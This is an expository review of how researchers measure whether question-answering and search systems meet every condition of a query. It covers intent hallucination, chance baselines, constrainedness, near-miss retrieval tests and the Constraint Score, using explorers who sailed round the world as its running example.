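# Measuring whether question-answering systems follow the conditions of a query

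## What it means for an answer to follow the conditions of a question

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and answers it in ordinary language. Many questions include conditions, each of which is a single requirement that the answer must meet. For example, the answer to "List three European explorers who sailed round the world and were not born in Portugal" must be a list, it must contain three names, and each person named must be European, be an explorer, have sailed round the world, and have been born outside Portugal. A system can break a condition even when every sentence it writes is true, and a check for false statements won't detect the error.

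Researchers test for this in two main settings. In closed-book answering, the model relies only on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented answering, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. A search agent issues its own searches, over many steps, before it answers. These settings require different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on separate sets of questions for memory, web search and answering from a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on the memory questions and 73.2% on the search questions, but these percentages are not directly comparable because the question sets differ. The models' rankings can be compared, and they change between settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the newer Gemini 3 Pro on supplied documents, 74.2% to 69.0%, but trailed it by about twenty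 points on search.

### Truth, support and compliance

An answer is factually accurate if its statements are true, and grounded if they agree with the documents supplied to the model. It follows the conditions of a query if it meets the query's requirements, and an accurate and grounded answer can still fail to do this.

Suppose a user supplies an encyclopedia page and asks, "Who brought the ship Victoria back to Spain from the expedition that Magellan began, and in what year?" The right answer is Juan Sebastián Elcano, in 1522.

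| What the page contains | The answer | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Elcano's name, and the year misprinted as 1532 | "Elcano, in 1532" | Factual accuracy |
| Elcano's name, and no year | "Elcano, in 1522" | Groundedness |
| Elcano's name and the year 1522 | "Elcano" | Following the conditions: the user also asked for the year |

The first row relies on a lenient reading of "in what year", under which any year counts as an answer. If the condition is to give the *right* year, the false answer breaks it too. Most conditions on content also depend on facts, so checking whether an answer meets them requires checking those facts. For example, whether Magellan meets the condition "not born in Portugal" depends on where he was born.

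Published examples separate the same properties, though not always cleanly. In one example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place "according to the doc", and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but it is not grounded in the document and it ignores the phrase "according to the doc", so two properties fail together. *HalluLens* also gives the opposite case, in which a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest summer games. That answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with everything the model received.

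*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the third kind of failure as a practical scoring problem, since a model can earn a high groundedness score by writing very little. Asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report, a model can reply that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges, and the report will support every word. The leaderboard therefore adds a separate check, in which language models first judge whether the answer addresses the request at all. An answer that does not is counted as inaccurate, however well grounded it is. Because the judges give a single yes or no for the whole request, an answer that meets five of six conditions could easily pass.

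### Two definitions of the failure

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, gave the name "intent hallucination" to answers that omit or misinterpret parts of the query, whether or not they are factually true. ("Hallucination" is the field's usual word for fluent output that is false or has no support.) Their formal definition starts from a function that assigns to each query q a set of conditions, C(q) = {c₁, …, cₖ}, each one a short statement of a single requirement. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. In the ideal case those probabilities depend on the conditions alone:

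P(y | q) = P(y | C(q))

Hao and colleagues argue that the model often behaves as if the query had a different set of conditions, Ĉ(q), so the answer comes from P(y | Ĉ(q)). The intent hallucination is the difference between that answer and one drawn under the actual conditions, C(q).

An omitted condition is in C(q) but missing from Ĉ(q), while an invented condition is in Ĉ(q) but has no counterpart in C(q). In the standard example of invention, a user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model writes one as if the article were there.

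P is the model's own distribution on both sides of the comparison. The "ideal" answer is what this model would write if it applied every condition, including any factual errors it would make. For example, a model that applies the condition "from Spain" but has wrongly learned that Magellan was Spanish shows no deviation when it names him.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses I(q) for the set of explicit and implicit instructions in a query. It calls an answer a "faithfulness hallucination" if the answer fails to satisfy at least one instruction in I(q). In the survey's example, a user asks when Biden took office as president and whom he defeated. The answer "Biden assumed the office of U.S. President on January 20, 2021" is correct, but it is a faithfulness hallucination because it leaves out the opponent. The definition compares the answer with the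 request itself, regardless of how the model interpreted the query.

The two definitions agree on the plain case and part company on others. Take a request for three explorers from Spain who sailed round the world:

| What happened | Do C(q) and Ĉ(q) differ? | Does an instruction go unmet? |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops "from Spain" and names Magellan | Yes | Yes |
| The model drops "from Spain" and happens to name three Spaniards | Yes | No |
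| The model keeps every condition but has Magellan down as a Spaniard | No | Yes |
| The model adds "before 1600" unasked and names three Spaniards who qualify | Yes | No |

(The second row is arguable. Hao and colleagues place the hallucination in the deviation between answers, and a lucky answer may not deviate.)

Hao and colleagues' definition therefore explicitly includes invented conditions. Li and colleagues' definition includes an invention only when it causes the answer to violate a stated instruction. The made-up summary would count because it does not summarize the user's article, but it would be recorded only as an unmet instruction, without noting that the model had supplied its own input. The survey's definition is probably closer to the complaint a user would make, but repairing the model requires the distinction in the other definition, because a missing condition and a false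 belief need different repairs.

### The Magellan example

Hao and colleagues open with the example query "List three Spain European Explorer who have circumnavigated the globe." GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lists Ferdinand Magellan first and adds that he sailed under the Spanish flag though he was born in Portugal. They attribute this answer to the model omitting "from Spain", and label it factually accurate yet hallucinated.

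The label is doubtful because it is false to list Magellan among people who have sailed round the world. He died in battle at Mactan, in the Philippines, on 27 April 1521, and Elcano brought the surviving ship home in September 1522. Magellan had reached the Malay Archipelago years earlier by the eastward route, in Portuguese service, so his voyages taken together nearly circle the globe, but the query asks for a complete circumnavigation. The example is meant to show a true answer that misses one condition, but this answer breaks two, and the second error looks more like a common false belief than an omission.

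The break that the example does concern, the one about Spain, has several possible causes too:

- The model dropped the condition and answered a query about European explorers in general.
- The model held a false belief about Magellan. Its own remark about Portugal makes a mistake over his birthplace unlikely here, but another model could give the same name and no remark.
- The model had no better candidates to hand. They exist: besides Elcano there is Andrés de Urdaneta, who got home in 1536, and Martín Ignacio de Loyola, who went round twice in the 1580s. A model that learned little about these men, and has to produce *three* names, can keep the number only by giving up something else.
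- The model read "Spain" as "sailing for Spain", which is how its remark about the flag reads. The wording of the query hardly rules this out.

A stricter version of the question removes the last of these. Asked for three explorers from Europe who had sailed round the world before the 1700s and "were not born in England or Portugal", GPT-4o again named Magellan, "although originally from Portugal". The answer includes the fact that disqualifies him. Hao and colleagues conclude from such cases that models know when they are omitting a condition, and they connect the pattern with a preference for famous subjects. The first conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A language model writes from left to right, so GPT-4o had already produced the name when it added the remark about Portugal. The remark shows that the model could produce the fact, but not that the fact affected its choice of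 name. It also leaves open whether the model could have found a third explorer who qualified.

To separate omission from ignorance, an evaluator has to test independently whether the model has the relevant knowledge. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) label the two cases HK−, where the model does not have the correct answer, and HK+, where it has the knowledge but still answers wrongly. They found that HK+ cases were prevalent across models and datasets.

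*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conditions. Each of its 2,925 closed-book questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds one decisive fact that rules out exactly one of them. The model must choose between the two names. Two separate questions test whether it knows the decisive fact about each person. Because the model is given both names, its errors cannot come from a lack of candidates, which leaves missing knowledge or a failure to use what it knows.

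Hu and colleagues tested four model families at two levels of reasoning effort, and error rates across these eight setups ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort was wrong on 23.9% of the questions, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both probes correctly. Across all eight setups, that share ranged from 36% to 80%. Errors with both probes wrong never exceeded 5.5% of the total. The remaining errors had one probe wrong, and ignorance may well explain many of those. In every setup the error rate was higher when the model missed at least one probe, so knowledge plainly matters. But a good part of the failures happened when the model had the relevant facts available. When both scientists' profiles were included in the prompt, six of the eight setups produced no errors.

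In Hu and colleagues' results, the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every setup had a *lower* error rate on those questions than on the others. A general preference for famous people is therefore too simple an explanation for the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that particular associations, such as those between a person and a prize or an institution, draw the model to the wrong candidate. Their questions forced a choice between two named scientists, so the result may not carry over to an open request for three explorers, where fame may decide which names come up in the first place.

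### Why neither set of conditions is simply given

The formal definition treats C(q) as known, but in practice someone has to write it down, and people follow different rules for doing so. In the request "Find me a cheap, quiet hotel near the station, I'm travelling with a baby," a room with space for a cot is an implied condition, which the definition of Li and colleagues includes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a study that extracts users' conditions from long coding sessions, counts only what the user explicitly stated and excludes vague goals and inferred preferences, so its rule would exclude the cot. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) splits queries to search agents into single restrictions and keeps the objective ones. Under that rule, "quiet" is probably excluded, and the baby is background information. The same answer could satisfy every condition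 under one rule and miss two under another.

Ignoring implied conditions can also lead to wrong answers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. The user never said that the car has to be there, but any sensible reader would assume it.

Conditions also differ in whether they are requirements or preferences. *ATLAS-Bench* (2026), a test of searches for local businesses, labels requirements as hard and preferences as soft. Human reviewers checked 133 conditions and disagreed with the hard-or-soft label on 14, but with the subjective-or-objective label on only 3. It seems easier for people to judge whether "quiet" is a matter of taste than whether the user would accept a noisier place.

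Hao and colleagues sort conditions into three levels. Place, time, subject and action are mandatory, and qualifiers and quantities are important. Everything else, such as exclusions, is optional, meaning desirable but not required. This has an odd result in their own example, where the condition that Magellan breaks, "not born in England or Portugal", is an exclusion. Unless the model that extracts the conditions classifies it as a place condition, the answer does not strictly have to meet it.

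Ĉ(q) is even harder to determine, because it describes how the model behaves and cannot be observed directly. The usual evidence is the answer, but many different sets fit the same answer. The answer "Magellan" would fit a set without "from Spain", a set with "sailed for Spain" in its place, or the correct set combined with a mistake about Magellan. Hao and colleagues describe their detection method as a comparison of Ĉ(q) with C(q). To compute their Constraint Score, however, they ask a language model whether the answer satisfies each member of C(q), and they never reconstruct Ĉ(q). The score is close to the survey's definition, with weights added, and an invented condition does not lower it if the answer still satisfies all the stated ones.

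Probe questions like those of Hu and colleagues can rule out that a model does not know a fact, but they are also evidence from behaviour. Hu and colleagues give a mathematical account in which a frequent association from training outweighs the condition in the prompt. They note that they could not observe those inner weightings, or the training data, in any of the models they tested.

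## When a dropped condition changes the answer, and what makes a question hard

An evaluator usually sees only the answer, so a test question can expose a dropped condition only if dropping it would change the answer. Elementary set theory settles when that happens. Treat each condition as a yes-or-no test on candidates. For any set of conditions P, let Ans(P) be the candidates that pass every test in P. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, a study of how to build hard search questions, write this as

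Ans(P) = {x ∈ X : c(x) = 1 for all c ∈ P}

where X is the pool of candidates and c(x) = 1 means that candidate x meets condition c. Removing a test never shrinks the set, so if C is the full list of conditions, Ans(C without c) contains everything in Ans(C) and possibly more. A model that drops c but has its facts right will answer from the larger set. Its answer can go wrong only if the larger set has members outside Ans(C). If the two sets are equal, c is redundant, and the omission leaves no trace in the answer.

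Take eight sailors and a question with three conditions:

| Candidate | Sailed round the world | Born in Spain | Not born in Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elcano | yes | yes | yes |
| Urdaneta | yes | yes | yes |
| Loyola | yes | yes | yes |
| Drake | yes | no | yes |
| Cavendish | yes | no | yes |
| Balboa | no | yes | yes |
| Magellan | no | no | no |
| Da Gama | no | no | no |

Elcano, Urdaneta and Loyola meet all three conditions. Dropping "sailed round the world" adds Balboa to the answer, and dropping "born in Spain" adds Drake and Cavendish. Dropping "not born in Portugal" changes nothing, because nobody born in Spain was born in Portugal.

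Deleting "born in Spain" from the question does not make the Portugal condition testable. None of the Portuguese-born sailors in this pool completed the voyage, so "sailed round the world" already excludes them. Adding a Portuguese-born sailor who completed it would remove that redundancy, but no new candidate could remove the redundancy between the Spain and Portugal conditions, because nobody is born in both countries.

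By the same reasoning, GPT-4o could not have answered "Magellan" to the stricter explorer question by dropping only the Portugal condition, unless it also wrongly treated him as having finished the voyage.

### The chance baseline

Even when a condition is not redundant, a model that ignores it will sometimes comply by luck. Suppose a share p of the candidates that meet all the other conditions also meets c. A model that ignores c and picks among those candidates at random complies at rate p. If it applies c on a share a of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its compliance rate is

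r = a + (1 − a)p, which gives a = (r − p) / (1 − p)

| p | Ignores c every time | Applies c half the time | Applies c every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 100% |

A compliance rate of 95% therefore means that the model applied the condition half the time if p is 0.9, and about 94% of the time if p is 0.2. A high p also makes models harder to tell apart with a small sample. With 100 questions and p = 0.9, a model that ignores the condition is expected to score 90%, with a standard error of 3 points, so it is hard to distinguish from a model that applies the condition half the time and is expected to score 95%. With p = 0.2, the same two models would be expected to score 20% and 60%, which are easy to tell apart.

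Asking for several names lowers the baseline. If each name meets the condition independently, three names all meet it by luck 73% of the time at p = 0.9 and 0.8% of the time at p = 0.2. In the table of sailors, a model that ignores "born in Spain" chooses three of five, and one of the ten possible choices contains only Spaniards.

The random pick is a simplification, since models name some candidates much more readily than others. The relevant figure is how often the tested model's answers would meet c even if it ignored c. An evaluator can estimate this by asking the question with c deleted and counting how many of the answers meet c.

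Published scores can be close to such a baseline. *RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gave models 100 candidates per question, asked which ones were answers, and scored their choices by F1, which combines the share of chosen candidates that are right with the share of right candidates that the model chose. Choosing all 100 every time, without reading the question, scored 33.5. OPT-175B, a large language model, scored 38.5 when given eight worked examples.

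### Constrainedness, number, fame and topic

The usual measure of how much a condition rules out is its constrainedness. Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *KITAB*, define it as 1 − S/N, where S of N candidates satisfy the condition. If N counts only the candidates that meet the other conditions, constrainedness is simply 1 − p. KITAB is a set of questions about books, each of which names an author and adds one or two conditions on the title or date. Its average values for single added conditions show how far the chance baseline can vary within one dataset:

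| Condition on the book | Average constrainedness | Complies by chance |
|---|---|---|
| No city name in the title | 0.08 | 92% |
| No person's name in the title | 0.23 | 77% |
| Set number of words in the title | 0.53 | 47% |
| First published between two given years | 0.80 | 20% |
| Title starts with a given letter | 0.90 | 10% |

A model that never checked for city names would still score very well on the first row. About 8% of the questions with one added condition have no matching book, so any title the model gives is wrong.

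A demanding condition lowers a raw score in two ways. It leaves fewer right answers for the model to find, which makes the question harder, and it makes the model less likely to be right by luck.

Adding conditions to a question also lowers the share of fully correct answers, even if the model handles each condition as well as before. A model that meets each condition 90% of the time, independently, meets all of three conditions 73% of the time and all of ten 35% of the time. To claim that long queries *overload* a model, an evaluator has to show a steeper fall than this.

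Fame affects how hard a question is because a model has probably read more about famous people and places. Researchers outside the developer usually can't count mentions in the training data, so they need a substitute. Abdin and colleagues use the number of site links in an author's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They preferred this to page visits, which vary by season.

A question's topic affects both what models have learned about it and how complete the answer key is. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) built queries from Wikipedia categories in four domains. On single-category queries, its best system reached an F1 of 0.436 for books and 0.209 for plants. Small test sets cannot measure such differences reliably. For example, *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) has 200 questions across eight topic groups, and only twelve (6%) are about science and technology.

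These four variables tend to vary together unless someone controls for it. In KITAB, average constrainedness is 0.67 for questions with one added condition and 0.87 for questions with two, so a lower score on the two-condition questions could come from the extra condition or from the higher constrainedness. Zhong and colleagues found that questions with more conditions and questions with fewer answers were both harder, and that questions with more conditions typically had fewer answers.

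An evaluator can fix this by crossing the variables, which means including every combination of their levels. With three different numbers of conditions, two levels of constrainedness, two levels of fame and four topics, there are 48 combinations, or 2,400 questions at 50 per combination. The evaluator can then compare questions that have one condition with questions that have three, among equally obscure authors on the same topic.

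Even with crossing, no design can fix both the share of candidates that all the conditions leave together and the share that each leaves alone as the number of conditions changes. Suppose the conditions together must leave 10% of the candidates. A single condition must then leave 10%, while two independent conditions of equal strength each leave about 32%, and three each leave about 46%. The chance baseline for each condition therefore rises from 10% to 46%, although the question as a whole is no less demanding. Comparisons of individual conditions should therefore use scores corrected for chance.

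### RoMQA and QUEST

Both datasets vary conditions systematically. Zhong and colleagues started from Wikidata facts and grouped conditions that shared at least two answers, such as "is a pianist" and "was born in Paris". From each group they generated up to five related queries by randomly removing or negating some conditions. They also deleted redundant conditions, as in "American presidents born in the US". Crowdworkers then turned the queries into ordinary questions, such as "Who was a pianist born in Paris?" and "Who was a Western classical music pianist, not born in Paris?"

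A model that ignores the birthplace will give similar answers to both questions, and at least one answer will be poor. Zhong and colleagues therefore score each group by its lowest-scoring question. Their best system that retrieved its own evidence fell from an F1 of 63.8 on individual questions to 37.9 on the lowest-scoring question in each group. Part of that fall is unrelated to conditions, because a minimum is almost always below an average. The rule of choosing all 100 candidates, for example, falls from 33.5 to 12.8. But a model trained with the right evidence supplied fell only from 95.0 to 83.4, so a large fall is not inevitable.

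Malaviya and colleagues combined categories through seven templates, using "and", "or" and "but not". For "and" queries, such as "1991 novels set in Iceland", they required more than 50 entities in each category but only 2 to 20 in the overlap. This is close to what the theory above requires. A system that drops one condition has more than 50 candidates, at most 20 of which are right, so p is always below 0.4.

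Dropping a condition joined by "or" leaves out right answers instead of adding wrong ones. A system that reads "novels set in Nanjing or Hebei" as "novels set in Nanjing" returns only right answers but misses the novels set only in Hebei. A test that checks only whether each listed novel fits the query will not catch this.

Malaviya and colleagues also found that on "A and B" queries, 83.3% of the wrong documents that the system accepted failed exactly one condition. A dropped condition would produce this pattern, but so would misjudging one property of a document. The researchers advise against reading too much into score differences between templates, because the templates differ in the size of their answer sets. The answer key is also incomplete, and so is any Ans(C) taken from it. On inspection, 28.8% of the supposedly wrong results were relevant.

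A system can also do well on such queries by matching topics. In *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026) retested search methods on QUEST and on LIMIT+, a set of 50,000 invented people described only by lists of things they like. A typical query is "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" They measured the share of right documents among the first 100 results. LogiCol, a method trained on logical queries from an expanded QUEST, fell from 42% on QUEST to 2% on LIMIT+. BM25, a decades-old formula that matches words, rose from 20% to 84%.

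Degenhart and colleagues conclude that much of the progress on QUEST reflects topical resemblance. That is plausible, but the collapse is weak evidence about how well systems *combine* conditions, because these systems already failed on queries with only one. LogiCol found only 1.5% of the right documents when the query named a single thing a person likes. GritLM-7B, which tied with LogiCol on QUEST, found 9.7% on those simple queries and 9.4% on the combined ones. Word matching is easy when the documents are literally lists of the query's words.

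LIMIT+ also illustrates the redundancy problem. Its "A but not B" queries average one right answer. The published procedure samples the attributes and does not require anyone to like both A and B, so some of these exclusions may rule out nobody. The "A and B but not C" queries average 128 right answers, which makes the two templates hard to compare.

### Documents that miss exactly one condition

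A more direct test pairs a correct document with a nearly identical one that fails a single condition, then checks which one the system ranks higher. *MultiConIR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with queries that set one to ten conditions about books, films, people, medical cases and legal documents. To make the second document, GPT-4o changed one sentence of the correct one so that it no longer met a condition. Random ranking would get half of these comparisons right.

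| System | Wins with one condition | Wins with ten |
|---|---|---|
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma (reads query and document together) | 91.1% | 56.1% |
| GritLM-7B (encodes each separately) | 82.1% | 76.0% |
| BM25 (matches words) | 28.6% | 39.9% |

In the first row, the number of conditions and the position of the broken condition change together. Under Lu and colleagues' formal definition, the near miss always breaks the *last* condition in the query, which is the first in a one-condition query and the tenth in a ten-condition query. In a case study of a related system, they saw attention weaken over later conditions, so position may account for part of the steep fall in that row. Breaking a randomly chosen condition would separate the two effects. BM25, a word-matching formula, ranks the wrong document higher about seven times in ten on the shortest queries. This suggests that the rewriting left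 a trace in the wording, a second flaw that Lu and colleagues also suspect.

More conditions can also make a search easier. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) uses the same dataset and counts how often the first 50 results contain no right document. For books, this happened on 7.9% of one-condition queries and 1.1% of ten-condition queries, since each extra condition supplies more words to match. Splitting the ten conditions into separate searches raised the figure to 16.1%. Ans({c}) is large for a single condition c, so the document that meets all ten is no more likely than others in that set to rank near the top. Extra conditions therefore help a system find the right document, but they also make it harder to tell that document from a near miss.

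Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, give a mathematical reason for that second effect. Many search systems represent the query and the document as sets of vectors, find the best match for each query vector, and average the results. In the construction that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, a query has m conditions, each of which accepts any of L values. A document that meets all m conditions scores 1/√L, and a document that misses one scores at most

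(m − 1) / (m√L)

One miss therefore removes at least a third of the score with three conditions, but at least a ninth with nine. They also prove that, in this construction, a system with a single vector per document can rank every right document above every wrong one only if the length of its vectors grows exponentially with m.

Their test set, ANDOR, applies the idea to a clothes shop with 50,000 invented products. Each test query has seven to nine required categories and lists several acceptable values for each. In one example, the shopper accepts office, beach, formal wear and five other occasions. The near miss meets the other eight requirements but suits only casual wear, school, dinner and resorts. Other documents miss exactly two or three categories. A rule computes every label, so no human or model has to judge.

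Agarwal and colleagues also vary the average number of acceptable values in each condition from 3.5 to 11.5. Longer lists make each condition easier to satisfy, but performance fell as the lists grew. Every test query has exactly two correct products, so the fall can't be due to a change in the number of answers. Less restrictive queries are evidently not always easier to answer, at least for a system that has to read the whole list.

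Labels are less certain outside invented worlds. *CA-HNM* (2026) notes that a document without a "relevant" label may still be relevant, because nobody has judged every document. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) uses a model to check similar scientific papers and keeps those that fail some condition as hard wrong answers, so its labels depend on the model's judgement. *CoDeR* (2026) adds a category for documents that are on topic but neither satisfy nor violate the condition. A yes-or-no test lacks this category, so it can't distinguish a page that omits an explorer's birthplace from one that gives it as Lisbon.

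Recording which condition a near miss breaks also helps. *TRIAD* (2026), a test of searches that mix images and text, labels wrong results by the requirement they violate and groups queries by their mix of positive and negative conditions. Other kinds of wrong results can rank highly more often than near misses. In *MIPR* (2026), a test of product search, products that were related to the query but did not serve the shopper's purpose reached the top ranks much more often than products that broke a condition. The two rates come from different sets of queries, so the comparison is rough.

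### How few conditions a search may need

A question may be hard for a search agent because the evidence is hard to reach. Deng and colleagues built their framework, FORT, around the observation that a question with many clues may still have a short solution. They call a subset P of the conditions "identifying" if Ans(P) contains only the right answer, y*. An agent that has verified an identifying subset can answer without checking the other conditions.

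If some identifying subset leaves out c, then dropping c cannot change the answer. In a question with a single right answer, a test can therefore detect an omission only if the dropped condition belongs to *every* identifying subset. A question with ten clues may contain no such condition.

Deng and colleagues derive a lower bound on the cost of the search. They imagine a solver that works from evidence alone and write D(q) for the smallest expected number of searches it makes on question q when it succeeds. Then

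D(q) ≥ min Q(P) ≥ min max{M(P), dep(P)}

where both minimums run over all identifying subsets P. Q(P) is the fewest searches that verify P in a workable order. M(P) is the fewest searches that would gather the evidence if the solver could issue any search at any time. The term dep(P) is the length of the longest unavoidable chain in which one search needs a name or fact that an earlier one uncovered. The proof is short. Every successful run verifies some identifying subset, so it costs at least as much as the cheapest one, and any such route must both gather the evidence and follow its own chain. If a single search can verify an identifying subset, the bound on the left falls to one, however elaborate the question.

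Four shortcuts make questions cheaper than they look. Deng and colleagues give a worked case of each:

- **Shared evidence.** One page supports several clues at once. A question about a Samoan holding company has clues about its history and founder, and a single search result names Grey Investment Group along with several matching facts.
- **A clue that is too selective.** A question asks for the year that fits four events. One clue, the first regular colour broadcast by a US network, leads to 1951 by itself.
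- **A searchable phrase.** A question about a Canadian union leader repeats his remark that people "want to work, not protest". A search with that phrase returns his name, Jack Munro.
- **Prior knowledge.** Asked about a legendary queen who died after a naval battle, the model proposes Cleopatra before it has searched for anything.

To see how often this happens, they sampled 200 questions from each of several public datasets and ran the same agent on all of them. On OpenSeeker, successful runs took an average of 50.2 searches, but the right answer first appeared at round 2.5 on average. In 20% of those runs, the model named the answer before it appeared in any retrieved page. One round can include several searches, but that doesn't easily explain such a wide gap between the first two figures. With a weaker agent, the averages were 84.7 searches and round 9.3, so the numbers depend on both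 the question and the agent.

Searches made after the right name first appears can still be useful. An agent that sees the name in round two and then checks it against every condition is doing what the user wants, while another may spend the same number of searches repeating itself without making progress. Neither the number of searches nor the round in which the name first appears is enough to distinguish the two.

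The bound assumes that each condition is a yes-or-no fact and that exactly one candidate meets them all. It also assumes that the solver has no prior knowledge of the subject, uses only names it has read in the question or in retrieved pages, and never answers before it has verified an identifying subset. Only successful runs count towards the minimum, so a policy that rarely succeeds but is quick when it does can set it. Real agents guess and use prior knowledge, and nobody can compute the minimum over the open web. Even a unique answer is hard to guarantee. When Deng and colleagues audited 50 of their own questions that had needed no repair, they found that 94% had one.

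*Demystifying Deep Search* instead tests by experiment whether a question needs every fact in its chain of Wikipedia facts. A language model must fail without the facts, succeed with all of them, and fail again whenever any single fact is missing. The same leave-one-out check would work for the conditions of a query. Each condition would be deleted in turn, and the question kept only if every deletion enlarges the set of right answers.

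## Scoring an answer condition by condition

An evaluator can show a language model the question and the answer and ask for one overall mark. Alternatively, the evaluator can list the question's conditions, check the answer against each one, and add up the results. InfoBench, a 2024 test by Qin and colleagues, took this second approach before the work on intent hallucination, splitting instructions into smaller requirements. Both approaches usually rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

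### The Constraint Score

Hao and colleagues compute their Constraint Score with two prompts, both of which go to GPT-4o by default. The first prompt turns the query into a list of conditions:

1. The model checks that the query includes everything the task needs. If a user asks for a summary of an article and attaches none, extraction stops and the model asks for the article.
2. The model identifies the subject, the action and the context.
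3. It looks for requirements of place, time, subject, action, qualifier and quantity, and writes each one down separately.
4. It sorts them into the mandatory, important and optional levels, which have weights of 3, 2 and 1.

The second prompt contains the query, the list and the answer, and asks whether the answer satisfies each condition, yes or no. The score is then

Constraint Score = 10 × (total weight of the satisfied conditions) / (total weight of all conditions)

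Hao and colleagues interpret a score of 9 or more as strong adherence, 7 to 8 as partial satisfaction, and 7 or less as a sign of major intent hallucination.

Suppose a model answers two questions with "Elcano, Urdaneta and Drake". Question A asks for three European explorers from Spain who sailed round the world. Question B asks for three European explorers who sailed round the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Drake was born in England, so he fails one condition of each question.

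| Condition | Type and level | Weight in A | Weight in B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | Subject, mandatory | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Sailed round the world | Action, mandatory | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| From Spain | Place, mandatory | 3 | – | No |
| Before the 18th century | Time, mandatory | – | 3 | Yes |
| European | Qualifier, important | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Three names | Quantity, important | 2 | 2 | Yes |
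| Not born in England or Portugal | Exclusion, optional | – | 1 | No |
| **Total weight** | | 13 | 14 | |
| **Satisfied weight** | | 10 | 13 | |
| **Constraint Score** | | 7.7 | 9.3 | |

In both cases the user ruled out Drake and the model named him anyway. The answer to question B still counts as strong adherence because the user phrased the requirement as an exclusion. If the extracting model had classified the exclusion as a condition of place, its weight would have been 3 and the score 13/16, or 8.1.

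Hao and colleagues say they set the weights intuitively, partly to counterbalance how common mandatory conditions are. But giving mandatory conditions the largest weight increases their influence on the score. In a query with four mandatory conditions, two important ones and one optional one, the mandatory conditions make up 57% of the list but 71% of the total weight.

Each missed condition also lowers the score less when the query is longer. Missing one mandatory condition takes off 2.3 points when the total weight is 13, but only 1.2 points when it is 26, which is about the highest total that Hao and colleagues' queries typically reach. An answer that misses only one optional condition scores at least 9 whenever the total weight is at least 10.

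Averages of such scores can therefore look good even when most answers fail at least one condition. Hao and colleagues report both the average and the perfect rate, which is the share of answers that meet every condition. On their factual questions, GPT-4o averaged 8.62 but had a perfect rate of only 49%. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same strictness to each answer, scoring it by its worst result on any condition. With yes-or-no checks, the answer that includes Drake would score zero on both questions. This method seems closer to what a user wants when asking a short factual question, though it gives no credit to a model that meets nine conditions out of ten.

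In the yes-or-no check, each verdict covers the whole answer, so when a factual question calls for three names, one wrong name should lower the score as much as three wrong names. The scoring prompt includes no reference material, so the judge must supply facts such as Drake's birthplace itself. Hao and colleagues check facts against Wikipedia, but in a separate step that does not affect the score.

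### Does adding precision catch invented conditions?

The sum includes only the conditions in the query, so a condition that the model added doesn't count toward the score. If a model treats question A as if it also said "before 1600" and names Elcano, Urdaneta and Loyola, its answer still satisfies all five stated conditions and scores 10.

An invented condition lowers the score only if it makes the answer fail a real one. If the model adds "before 1530" instead, Elcano is the only one of those three who qualifies. The model gives one name where the user wanted three, and the score falls to 11/13, or 8.5. The list of failed conditions will show an evaluator the missing quantity but not the invented date condition.

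The opening check for missing inputs doesn't close this gap, because it examines the query, not the answer. When an input is missing, the check also stops the extraction, so there are no conditions to weigh. Hao and colleagues still report Constraint Scores for such queries, but they don't specify in their description of the method which conditions those scores cover. Oddly, their prompt for the overall-mark judge, which they use for comparison, includes a question about whether the answer introduces concepts or actions that are not in the query, but their prompt for scoring individual conditions doesn't.

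A natural repair is to penalise content that nobody asked for. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained*, propose a metric that does this. Their system, ConQual-Audit, evaluates whether an answer suits a particular user's preferences. It computes

- recall, R: the share of the conditions that the answer satisfies, with equal weights
- precision, P: the share of the answer's words that are in sentences supporting a satisfied condition
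- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here is how three answers to question A would score:

| Answer | R | P | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Spaniards, with "before 1600" silently added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three Spaniards, with a quarter of the words spent on their ships | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Elcano, Urdaneta and Drake, with nothing else | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The invented date limit still doesn't lower precision, because every sentence in the answer supports a stated condition. The background on ships lowers it more than the Englishman does. Precision in this sense measures padding, so it misses a condition that a model invents without adding words. Li, Zhang and colleagues also accept or reject an answer on recall alone, so precision doesn't affect that decision.

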